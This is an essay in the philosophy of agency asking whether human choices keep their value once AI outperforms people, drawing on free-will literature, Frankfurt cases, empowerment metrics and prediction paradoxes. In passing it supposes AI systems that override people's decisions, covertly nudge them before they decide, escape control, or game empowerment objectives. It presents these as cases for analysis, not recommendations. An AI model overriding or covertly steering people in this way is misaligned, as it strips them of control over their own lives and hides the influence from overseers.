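# Do human choices still matter once AI surpasses human intelligence?

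## Two views of human choice once AI is smarter than people

People who expect AI to surpass humans at judging, predicting and planning disagree about whether human choices would still matter. On the spectator view, people would only watch while a better decision-maker ran things, and their own choices would have no effect or value. On the necessity view, some knowledge, including knowledge of what is good for people, comes into existence only when people choose, test and judge, so their choices would still matter however intelligent machines became. Much of this disagreement repeats older arguments about free will and the good life. It became practical in late 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash among AI leaders and *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) warned that key decisions across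 society could soon pass to machines.

Both sides use the term *optimiser* for a system that searches for the actions that score best by some goal and carries them out. The searching part of this definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in reliably, but it is not an optimiser because the person who designed it did the searching. The debate about human choice concerns systems that also act on what they find, since a system that only gave advice would leave people to decide.

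A *superintelligence* is an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, uses nearly the same threshold. It calls for a ban on building such a system until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely.

*Human agency* is people's capacity to form aims, judge reasons, decide, and act on their decisions. Agency comes in degrees and is not unique to people. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) divides it into seven capacities: representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, attaching expected values to the options, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from surprises, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several of these capacities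 to a small degree. People also revise their final goals, whereas users and engineers still mostly set the goals of AI agents.

Something is *epiphenomenal* if other things cause it but it has no effects of its own. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley gave the example of a steam locomotive's whistle. The engine makes it sound, but the sound doesn't affect the engine. The *epistemic process* is everything involved in forming knowledge, from asking and testing to judging, correcting and accepting. It includes a clinical trial, and also a teenager learning from a summer in a restaurant kitchen that they don't enjoy cooking for strangers.

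By late 2026 no publicly known system was a superintelligence, but AI roughly matched the best human forecasters and had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a post by the team behind that benchmark, lists several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, though the human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a direct contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Chance easily explains that margin, which was down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals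 still finished ahead of every individual bot. Language models can also forecast the effects of social policies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested them on the plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a guess based on the average result of the other papers.

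### Ana's career

Ana is twenty-four and must choose between medicine and engineering. Suppose an AI system predicts how satisfied she will be at fifty, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its past predictions for people like her were off by half a point on average, while those people's own predictions were off by two points. It predicts 7.8 if she becomes an engineer and 6.9 if she becomes a doctor. Ana leans towards medicine.

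Ana's part of this story is realistic. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people predict their own feelings badly because they focus on one factor and ignore the rest, forget how well they cope with setbacks, and assume that their present state will last. The AI's part goes well beyond current systems. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested how well six models could predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories from their survey profiles. All six correctly predicted that better-off people are more satisfied on average, but within income groups their predictions varied 24 to 60 per cent less than the real answers did. Some narrowing is expected from any forecaster who sees only a profile, because best guesses about people vary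 less than people do. So either the models understate the differences between individuals, or the profiles leave out much of what makes one life differ from another, and probably both. Ana's AI would have to overcome these limits and also predict her life 25 years ahead.

AI can already influence such choices, though it can't yet predict their outcomes accurately. Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran a trial with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who faced decisions like Ana's. Some only imagined their futures. Others talked with an AI-made version of themselves, thirty years older and speaking in their own cloned voice, that had supposedly lived one of the options. Participants who met a single future self moved towards the path it had taken. When the system added a path they hadn't listed, such as bioengineering professor for someone torn between doctor and engineer, more people took up a new alternative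 than in the comparison group. The researchers warn that the avatars are simulations and may depict the future poorly.

### The spectator argument

The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* describes a stark version of the spectator picture, one of two futures its author can imagine. An AI that understood people better than they understand themselves could steer them to whatever outcome it wanted. People would still deliberate, but "only a faint illusory glimmer of human choice would remain". Some people in the industry expect something similar. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed builder at a large AI lab who said, quite casually, that they saw no destination for humanity other than permanent disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI.

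Neither of them quite says that human choices would be worthless. Getting to that conclusion takes an argument with three premises:

- S1: The AI chooses better than people in every domain.
- S2: So human choices either do not affect results or make them worse.
- S3: A choice has value only through its results.

If all three hold, human choices carry no value.

S2 seems to follow from S1 by arithmetic. Let V(a) be how well things go if someone takes action a, let a* be the AI's pick, and let h be the person's. If a* is the best action available, then V(h) − V(a*) is zero when the person picks something equally good and negative otherwise, so letting the person decide can make the outcome worse but not better. Using the AI's forecasts, the difference for Ana is 0 if she chooses engineering and −0.9 if she chooses medicine.

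S1 does not quite establish this, though. An AI may choose better than people overall in every domain and still not know something that Ana knows, such as how she felt on the hospital ward where she volunteered last summer. The best results would then come from an AI that took account of what she said and did, so S2 would be false even though S1 was true. To get from S1 to S2, a defender of the spectator view has to assume that the AI already knows everything Ana's choice could reveal, which is a much stronger assumption than superior skill.

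The word "better" also presupposes a standard. An optimiser picks whatever scores highest by its own goal, so S2 is plausible only for an *aligned* AI, one whose goal is what is good for people. If the AI has any other goal, a human veto could matter a great deal. Defenders of the spectator view usually assume the AI is aligned. One reader of the forum post asks why anybody would let individual humans, who are imperfectly aligned with our values, control a perfectly aligned superintelligence. Under that assumption, it is hard to defend human control by its results alone.

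Under S3, a choice that makes no difference has no value. The post does not seem to accept this. According to the post, an aligned superintelligence should rank the human *experience* of control high among its aims, even if the control is fake. Another reader comes closer to S3, preferring that a friendly AI make the big decisions instead of flawed officials, because ordinary people do not make those decisions anyway. That is a fair point about officials, but it applies poorly to Ana, who does make the decision about her own career and would notice if she stopped.

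Someone can therefore expect people to be spectators on some matters, such as tax law, but not on others, such as marriage. A commenter in the thread *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* found it hard to believe that people should still settle economic policy or legal frameworks once superintelligence exists. On further thought, the commenter could imagine good futures in which an AI enforced hard boundaries and left people a lot of agency inside them.

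### The necessity argument

The expression V(a) already contains something that the other side disputes. It treats the worth of Ana's career as a number fixed in advance, the same whoever does the choosing and however they go about it. Defenders of the necessity view think that at least some of what the AI would have to know is not there to be known until people have done their part. Their argument also has three premises:

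- N1: Some knowledge forms partly through agents choosing, testing and judging.
- N2: For some of that knowledge, the agents must be the people concerned.
- N3: Whatever is indispensable to such knowledge keeps its value.

If these hold, human choices keep their value however clever the machines become.

N1 is the easiest to accept. Chai and Railton point out that an agent acts on expectations that the outcome can contradict, so every action is also an experiment: "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." Ana's summer working on the ward also tested her idea of medicine.

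The argument depends almost entirely on N2. A forum essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, defends a version of it by comparing a superintelligence with the laws of physics. Physics already carries out everything Ana does, and on the essay's view of free will, she is no less the one deciding. The essay also compares her deciding to a computer program. A machine must follow a program's own steps, or it is running a different program. Similarly, the essay argues, a process that skips over how Ana would decide, or rewrites her brain along the way, produces somebody else's decision. It concludes that humans "can't become unnecessary for figuring out what they would decide".

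The logic seems right, but it only concerns what Ana would decide. It leaves open whether her decision shows what is *good* for her, so a defender of the spectator view can accept the essay's point and still hold that Ana would decide badly. The essay also allows the deciding to happen in life histories that the superintelligence only imagines. Ana's judgement would still be indispensable, but the superintelligence might never consult the real Ana.

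N3 is compatible with S3, though it may sound like a denial of it. If choosing is valuable because knowledge depends on it, its value comes from a result, the knowledge. A person could accept S3 along with the whole necessity argument, and would then reject the spectator view at S2, the claim that human choices add nothing. (People who think that choosing has worth in itself reject S3, which is a separate defence.) But if Ana's choice mattered only as a means to some piece of knowledge, it might stop mattering once that knowledge existed. Defenders of the necessity view therefore have to show that the need recurs, for example because Ana at forty will face questions she could not have framed at twenty-four.

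### Whose agency?

The statement that agency is indispensable to knowledge can mean at least three different things:

- Some agent's agency is indispensable. Without something that chooses, tests and judges, the knowledge does not form.
- Human agency in general is indispensable. Some people, somewhere, must do part of the work.
- Each person's own agency is indispensable. For certain knowledge about Ana, Ana herself must do it.

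If knowing what is good for Ana requires her own choices, then it requires a human's choices, and therefore some agent's. The reverse doesn't follow, because the agent might not be human and the human might not be Ana. Yet people often defend human choice, or each person's right to run their own life, with arguments that show only that some agent must choose.

Chai and Railton's paper contains a clear counterexample to that leap. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. It did a great deal of choosing, testing, judging and correcting with no human player involved. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends the idea beyond games. It defines an "epistemic AI agent" as one that pursues knowledge without sustained human input and shapes the stock of knowledge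 and the standards of evidence around it. The paper raises the concern that human review of such agents' work could become obsolete. Such systems would satisfy N1 on their own.

So the claim about human beings in general has to rest on something that people have and machines lack. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that human judgement differs from the output of language models in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking) and value. It concludes that language models imitate the surface of epistemic agency without being epistemic agents, and that judgement should remain accountable and under human direction. This is a serious argument about the models it describes, but a weaker one about superintelligence, because a later system built differently might close some of the gaps,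 and each gap closed would weaken the argument further.

A Swedish exchange from October 2026 shows another difficulty. Andreas Tranvik had defended knowledge as something human. In *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* (roughly, "Knowledge can remain human, even in the singularity"), Stenseke (2026) largely shared the wish to protect it, but replied that Tranvik's standard should also make us sceptical about letting humans deal in knowledge. The same reply works against any argument that favours human knowers over machines because of failings that people share.

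Even a sound argument for human agency in general would not show that Ana's own choice matters. Suppose the only way to learn what a medical career is like is for people to live one. Millions already have, so an AI could draw on their diaries, pay records, divorces and retirement speeches to tell Ana a great deal about being a doctor without her attending medical school. That knowledge would depend on other people's choices but not on hers. To defend her choice in particular, a defender of the necessity view has to identify something that those records cannot contain and that only she can supply. The likeliest candidate is how much the different goods in the two lives matter to her, such as the variety of one against the security of the other, which she may not have settled yet.

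## What it would mean for human choices to make no difference

It would hardly matter that only Ana can say how much variety and security mean to her if her choices had no influence on her life. According to S2, human choices either do not affect results or make them worse. People often call such choices "epiphenomenal", but the word then covers four different conditions:

- An *idle* choice has no effects. Ana ticks "medicine" on a form that no person or machine ever reads, and the AI enrols her in engineering, as it would have done without the form.
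- An *overridden* choice has an effect that something else cancels. Ana applies to medical school, and the AI withdraws the application and enrols her in engineering.
- A *redundant* choice leads to a result that would have come about anyway. Ana applies for engineering and gets in, but if she had applied to medical school, the AI would have withdrawn the application.
- An *unhelpful* choice has effects but improves nothing. Ana becomes a doctor and at fifty rates her life at 6.9, when engineering would have given her 7.8.

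Few choices are completely idle. Ana will remember ticking the box and may resent her engineering course because of it, so her choice was idle only in its effect on her career. An AI that would make her an engineer whatever she chose would override her choice if she picked medicine and make it redundant if she picked engineering. The same arrangement can therefore produce either condition, depending on what she picks.

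The arithmetic behind S2 supports only the claim that Ana's choice is unhelpful. If choosing medicine lowers her satisfaction by 0.9 points, her choice has made a difference, though it was a mistake by the AI's standard. For human choices to make no difference, an AI must also override them, or be ready to. Greater skill alone doesn't lead to that. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet people still choose their own moves in human tournaments. Whether an AI overrides people depends on how its developers built it, what the law allows and, if it has escaped control, what goal it pursues.

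### The exclusion argument

Philosophers of mind use "epiphenomenal" for something more drastic. Epiphenomenalists hold that events in the brain cause thoughts and feelings, but that thoughts and feelings have no physical effects. On this view, one brain event causes both Ana's sense of having decided and the movement of her hand towards the keyboard, and her sense of having decided does not cause the movement. William James, who rejected the view, compared such a mind to a shadow that has no effect on the traveller's steps, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999).

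The best-known modern argument that threatens to lead there is the exclusion argument. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, derives it from four claims:

- *Closure*: if a physical event has a cause at some time, it has a physical cause at that time.
- *Exclusion*: if an event has a sufficient cause at some time, no other event at that time is its cause, except in genuine cases of two causes each doing the whole job.
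- *Dependence*: what happens in the mind depends wholly on what happens in the body.
- *Distinctness*: mental properties are not physical properties.

Suppose Ana's decision on Sunday to apply to medical school causes her resolve on Monday to fill in the form. By dependence, some state of her brain on Monday is enough for the resolve, whatever came before. So the decision can only have caused the resolve by causing that brain state. But the decision depends on the state of her brain on Sunday, which is enough to cause Monday's brain state. Monday's brain state therefore has two candidate causes, the decision and Sunday's brain state. Exclusion allows only one, and closure requires a physical one. If Ana's decision is something more than the state of her brain, it causes neither Monday's brain state nor her resolve. Kim compares the apparent link between decision and resolve to the link between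 two successive shadows of a moving car.

For Kim, the possibility that the mind causes nothing is a bigger threat than determinism, because perception, memory and reasoning are causal processes too. If the mind causes nothing, people lose knowledge as well as agency, and the necessity view also fails.

Some dualists reply to the argument by rejecting closure, so that the mind can act on the body, and other philosophers reject exclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains. Kim, the argument's main defender, gives up distinctness wherever possible. On his view, beliefs and decisions can probably be defined by their causes and effects. Ana's decision is then the brain state that plays this role, and it has all of that state's effects. Only felt qualities, such as the way pain hurts, resist this kind of definition. *Mental Causation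 by Counterfactual Dependence* argues that many physical events would not have happened without certain mental events, and that this is enough to make the mental events their causes. Epiphenomenalists answer that a storm might not have come if the barometer had not fallen, yet barometers don't cause storms. In *Rejecting Epiphobia*, Baysan defends epiphenomenalism against the charge that it undermines agency, arguing that an epiphenomenalist can still distinguish actions that come from Ana's normal brain processes from actions that come from someone tampering with them.

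A powerful AI does not create this problem. None of the four claims involves a more intelligent agent, so if the argument is sound, human decisions were already powerless before anyone built a computer. An AI's plans would be equally powerless if they are distinct from the physical states of its chips. The argument also concerns a mental event and the brain state it depends on, whereas Ana and an AI are separate. If each of them did enough to make her an engineer, her career would have two independent causes, as a house fire does when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning both start it. The exclusion principle explicitly allows for such cases.

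An AI could stop Ana's decisions from having their usual effects, but only by intervening, for example by blocking an application or altering her brain. Kim suggests that many philosophers in Descartes's time were untroubled by the idea that human minds have no power to cause anything, because they took God to be the sole cause of everything. An AI would be the sole cause only if it did everything, including moving Ana's fingers.

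### The intervener who never intervenes

Redundant choices are harder to assess. Ana applies for engineering for her own reasons and the AI does nothing, but she would have become an engineer anyway. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a case with this structure to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Everyday judgements seem to support the principle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), we stop blaming Kurt for stealing John's lunch once we learn that a bully forced him to.

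*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide against the action, Black will make him decide in favour, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Black can tell in advance, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. In fact, Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to step in played no part in what he did. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to act as Black does could take his place.

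An AI that stepped in only when people were about to make a mistake would be such a machine. If Frankfurt is right, Ana could take full credit for choosing engineering even though the AI would have stopped her from choosing medicine.

Frankfurt's verdict offers Ana limited reassurance. It covers only the decisions on which she and the AI already agree. Black never has to act, but the AI would, because Ana is leaning towards medicine, which it counts as a mistake. Jones also knows nothing about Black. If Ana knew that something would catch her mistakes, she might take less care over her decisions, and the AI's readiness to step in would then have affected them. Finally, the verdict is only about responsibility. If Ana chose engineering herself, her choice still would not change where she ended up, and the verdict doesn't settle whether such a choice is worth anything.

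Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's case works. Some argue that free choices are unpredictable in principle, so Black has to wait until Jones has begun to choose, which gives Jones a moment to choose differently. Others accept that Black can predict the choice but argue that Jones still had a small alternative, because he could have acted under Black's control instead of on his own. Frankfurt's defenders dismiss this as a "flicker" of freedom, too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. Stump (1999), in *Alternative Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the flicker defence treats "acting on one's own" as an action in itself, which is either a confusion or allows someone to construct a new Frankfurt case against the defence.

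Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks the case has misled people because it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of intervener. A *conditional* intervener reacts to the first wrong move, so Jones can still begin to choose otherwise, or at least try, like a man who happily stays in a room without knowing the door is locked. A *counterfactual* intervener reacts to some earlier sign, before Jones has begun to choose. Most philosophers in the debate assume that this removes every alternative.

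Vihvelin disagrees, and tells a story about a coin. You always bet on tails against a friend of Black's. Each morning Black predicts that evening's toss. If the coin is going to land tails, he rigs it to land heads, and if heads, he leaves it alone. When he leaves it alone, the coin is fair and has a 50 per cent chance of tails, so you lose fairly. The coin never lands tails, but on those tosses it could have. Similarly, when Black leaves Jones alone, Jones could have chosen otherwise.

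This seems right about any single toss. It is less reassuring for someone who has to live under the arrangement, and Vihvelin grants that you would be crazy to go on betting once you knew about Black. Ana could freely make each decision that the AI left alone, and the AI could still settle the overall course of her life.

Vihvelin's distinction is also useful for comparing AI systems. Suppose one AI waits until Ana applies to medical school and then refuses her application. She can remember the attempt and complain about it, and a journalist or a court could count it alongside other people's. Another AI notices her interest in medicine early and nudges her out of it before she has decided anything. Ana becomes an engineer in both cases, but nobody looking from the outside could tell the second AI from one that people agreed with.

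### Measuring influence in bits

Frankfurt's case separates responsibility from influence, and influence has a measure of its own. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for something that sugar does for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. All three bring more options. They defined an agent's *empowerment* as the largest amount of information that can pass from its actions to what its sensors pick up later. The world is treated like a noisy telephone line, on which the agent sends a message by acting and receives it by perceiving what follows:

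empowerment = the maximum, over p(a), of I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of each action. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits that the later state reveals about the action. An agent with no control over what it senses has an empowerment of zero. Later researchers often use the state of the world as S instead of the sensor reading.

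Suppose Ana picks engineering or medicine. The AI lets a choice of engineering stand but turns a choice of medicine into engineering with probability q. If she picks medicine with probability p, she ends up in medicine with probability p(1 − q). The information that gets through is h(p(1 − q)) − p·h(q), where h(x) = −x log2 x − (1 − x) log2(1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability x. Choosing p to make this as large as possible gives her empowerment:

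log2(1 + (1 − q) q^(q/(1 − q)))

| Probability q that the AI turns medicine into engineering | Ana's empowerment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | about 0.32 bits |
| 0.9 | about 0.05 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits |

(The values for 0 and 1 are limits.) When q is 0.5, half of Ana's choices of medicine still take effect, but she has lost about two-thirds of her empowerment. Someone who finds her in engineering can no longer be sure what she chose, though finding her in medical school would still show that she chose it.

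The measure distinguishes a choice that makes no difference from one that makes no improvement. When q is 1, Ana has zero bits over her career, whether she picks medicine and the AI overrides her or picks engineering and her choice is redundant. If the AI leaves her alone, she has the full bit even if her choice is unhelpful. Jones would have zero bits over his action, however responsible he was for it.

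But empowerment depends only on what Ana could do, so it stays at 1 bit even if she never seriously considers medicine. It would stay at 1 bit even if the AI swapped her choices every time, making her an engineer when she picked medicine and a doctor when she picked engineering, because her career would still reveal her choice. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about the options. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal in the dark that can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

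These gaps matter more now that researchers are using empowerment as a goal for AI assistants. The goal is attractive because the assistant does not have to guess what a person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), an assistant learns to write the text that a language model can easily predict, such as boilerplate code. The person had little real choice in those parts and can then concentrate on the design decisions. But giving one person more options can take them from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates this with an assistant that serves a single user among bystanders with their own aims. An assistant that kept every hospital placement open for Ana would leave fewer for her classmates.

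An assistant might also maximise influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. A robot decides which controls work. If it enables a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If it enables the controls that lead to the goals, only 13 histories are possible, or about 3.70 bits, because the person either reaches one of the four goals at one of the three steps or reaches none. A robot maximising empowerment would therefore choose the switches, and the person would never reach a goal. An AI could similarly score well by letting Ana control every light bulb in her house while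 it chose her career.

Measuring how clearly events reveal a person's goal doesn't solve the problem either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this quantity *goal revelation* and prove that it can never exceed empowerment. In one of their examples, people who use a working interface attain their goal 90 per cent of the time. After someone rewires it so that each of two goals leads to the other's outcome, they never attain it. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases. These examples are deliberately flawed, but the measures also diverge without such flaws. In 1,000 random environments of 50 situations each, the same situation had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation only 57.8 per cent of the time.

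The obvious remedy is to measure whether people could get what they might want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might desire, and takes account of what people know about the AI's actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds up such power across people and over time, in a way meant to be fair to all of them. On such a measure, Ana would lose power if the AI swapped her choices without telling her, and she would gain little from the light bulbs. The measure still depends on which goals its designers think she might have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their three measures is a safe goal for an AI by itself.

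### Deciding in a world that something else runs

An AI could also run the world and still leave human decisions effective. Vladimir Nesov argues for this in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, the essay that compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics. Ana needs influence over her actions, Nesov holds, but she doesn't automatically lose it when something else gains influence over them too, or knows in advance what she will do. (Whether perfect prediction would make her choice redundant is a further question.)

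The comparison with physics has a weak point, which Nesov tries to repair. Unlike physics, a superintelligence might care whether Ana becomes an engineer, and people are easy to steer. The same Ana could lead very different lives depending on events, and a superintelligence could arrange those events. Nesov therefore considers all the life stories Ana might have had, which do not depend on what actually happens to her, and excludes some, such as those in which something rewrites her brain. Others contain no superintelligence or brilliant swindler, or only mild and harmless aids to her thinking. Her decisions in those stories, taken together, could serve as the standard for what she would *legitimately* decide. A superintelligence could not influence these decisions without making them illegitimate, and it could not help her with them unless she asked for help within the stories.

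If a superintelligence followed this standard, Ana's decisions would make a difference because it would act on them. But nothing forces it to follow the standard, and Nesov concedes that it might ignore people, much as an asteroid might hit Earth.

The standard could also work against Ana. Nesov mostly lets her decisions within the stories determine which stories count and how to combine them. Suppose most of the legitimate Anas choose engineering while the living one applies to medical school. An AI that followed the stories would have to override her, and could describe this as respect for her own decision. To avoid this, Nesov's view needs an extra rule giving priority to the living Ana's choice, at least when nobody has manipulated her.

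One commenter on the essay thought Nesov had missed the more likely danger, that people would defer to the AI instead of developing and keeping their skills. If parts of free will, such as controlling short-term urges, are skills, the commenter argued, they would weaken too. Nesov replied that the essay was about a different claim, that people naturally become unnecessary in a world that keeps them around. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it doesn't answer the commenter's worry.

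Empowerment falls only late in this kind of loss. If Ana accepts every suggestion the AI makes, she still has her full bit as long as she could refuse, and loses some of it only once she can no longer manage some of the alternatives. Users may also welcome the change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. An assistant trained to please Ana might therefore learn to make her decisions for her without ever overriding one.

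## Whether predicting a choice makes it redundant

An AI assistant that made Ana's decisions for her would first have to predict them. Suppose it can do this without error, and on Sunday it predicts that she will apply to medical school on Monday. Her choice on Monday may then seem to add nothing, because the AI had already predicted it.

But prediction alone does not make a choice redundant, because a mere predictor, unlike Frankfurt's Black, is not set up to step in. If Ana were going to choose engineering instead, a reliable AI would have predicted that. Her choice on Monday would become redundant only if the AI acted on its forecast, for instance by sending the form on Sunday evening.

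An outcome can be certain and still depend on what someone decides. Hieronymi (2026) illustrates this with two examples in *Prediction and Decision*. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness whatever they decide, so the outcome is uncertain but beyond their influence. For someone who is sure they will marry their partner, the wedding is certain only because of what they will decide. It is sensible to plan around the illness, but a person who merely waited to see whether the wedding happened would have misunderstood the situation.

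Predicting and deciding depend on different reasons. A tennis player may expect to lose because the opponent is stronger, or decide to lose in order to save energy. In another of Hieronymi's cases, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime by controlling your thoughts. You believe them, so you expect to walk. But expecting to walk doesn't make you do it, and for you to walk intentionally, the scientists still have to make you decide to.

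### MacKay's argument

If Ana hears the forecast, it becomes one of the causes of her choice. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay used this fact to argue that people could choose freely even if their brains were completely mechanical. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can read a person's brain and calculate what it will do next. If the scientist writes down how fast the person is breathing, reading the note may excite her and change her breathing, which makes the note slightly wrong. The scientist can allow for that in advance and write a note that will be correct once the person has read it.

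MacKay thinks this is impossible when the note describes the part of her brain that will take in the note. Believing the note would change that part and make the description out of date. To allow for the change, the scientist would have to describe her brain as it would be after she received the note. The scientist can be right to believe the description while keeping it from her, but she would be wrong to believe it. MacKay concludes that her choice is "logically indeterminate" for her until she makes it, even if an observer can predict it.

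MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, argues that Ana can accept the theory and data behind a prediction of her free choice without being logically committed to the prediction. It therefore doesn't require her "unconditional assent", MacKay's term for the assent that a claim requires when everyone who accepts the theory and data behind it is logically committed to it, whether they like it or not. The date of the next eclipse is such a claim for anyone who accepts the astronomy.

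This establishes less than MacKay wanted. Suppose the AI assumed that Ana would hear nothing. Then it found that she will choose medicine *if she hears nothing*. Ana can believe that too, and it remains true even if she hears it and picks engineering. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, finds a reply along these lines by John Watkins convincing, and adds that a forecaster might include the forecast's own effects from the start. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reject MacKay's notion of truth altogether, because it would prevent the truth about an action from depending on events that help cause the action. But if Ana hears a forecast that assumed she never would, she still has no reason to accept it as a prediction of what she will now do.

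### The person who does the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that some choices are unpredictable even when the prediction is kept secret from the chooser. The chooser in his example cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets, a motive he thinks is common in cards, business, love and war. She could toss a coin, but if she has all the predictor's information and enough time to calculate, she can do better by working out the prediction herself and then doing something else.

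For the proof, suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose medicine. She works this out and chooses engineering, so the information implied something false. True information therefore can't imply any particular choice, which means the predictor can't make a justified forecast, even one it keeps secret.

Scriven uses an experiment to argue that people could defy even a predictor who knew everything about them. One person guesses aloud whether another will turn his head left or right, and the second person turns it the other way. Even a blind guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the second person has almost certainly done the opposite of what that predictor would have announced at least once.

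*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) points out that the proof tacitly assumes the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the chooser will do, which depends on her calculations, and she has to reproduce the predictor's calculations, which include its calculations about her. The more computing either of them does, the more the other needs. Perhaps for every chooser there could be a predictor powerful enough to finish, and for every predictor a chooser powerful enough to finish. It doesn't follow that two of them could both finish against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other. If only the predictor finishes, its secret forecast is right. If it doesn't finish, it has to guess, and a wrong guess shows only that it needed more computing power.

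This objection matters a great deal for Ana, who could never reproduce a superintelligence's calculations. Even if she were determined to defy its forecasts, they could be right if it kept them secret. But if the AI tells her it expects her to choose medicine, she can choose engineering without calculating anything.

Even a very simple machine could defy a prediction. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other. Suppose the prediction comes from an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe at some past moment. It seems that the intelligence can't be wrong, but also that the device must prove it wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

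Rummens and Cuypers express the paradox using P for the prediction and A for the action. The prediction is correct if P = A, but the device does the opposite of what is predicted, so A = not-P. A correct prediction would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible. The outcome may still be completely determined. If the predictor always announces "red" when it finds no solution, the green light will come on, and the predictor can know this. But it can't announce "green" without making that prediction false. An observer outside the universe could predict the light correctly, because the device could not react to the prediction.

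Philosophers still disagree about why such an intelligence and such a device cannot meet. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, proposes that some facts about the universe's initial conditions are unknowable from inside it. Dorst prefers the view that the laws of nature merely summarise everything that ever happens, including in the future, so nobody inside the universe could know all the laws while such a device was still in the future.

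Whichever explanation is right, defying predictions can't be a special mark of human agency if two light bulbs and a switch can do it. Agency also doesn't require being unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who helps a neighbour repair a shed, as predicted, because they see no good reason not to. Being predictable doesn't make the helper less free, which is a problem for any proposal to test for lost agency by how well a machine can predict people's choices.

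Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions they hear. Someone who learns that a forecaster means to manipulate them, or that a forecast relies on an urge they would rather not have, can decide to act against the forecast. Ana would have this control only over forecasts the AI shared with her, so the AI's secrecy would matter even if it never interfered.

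### When an announced forecast can be right

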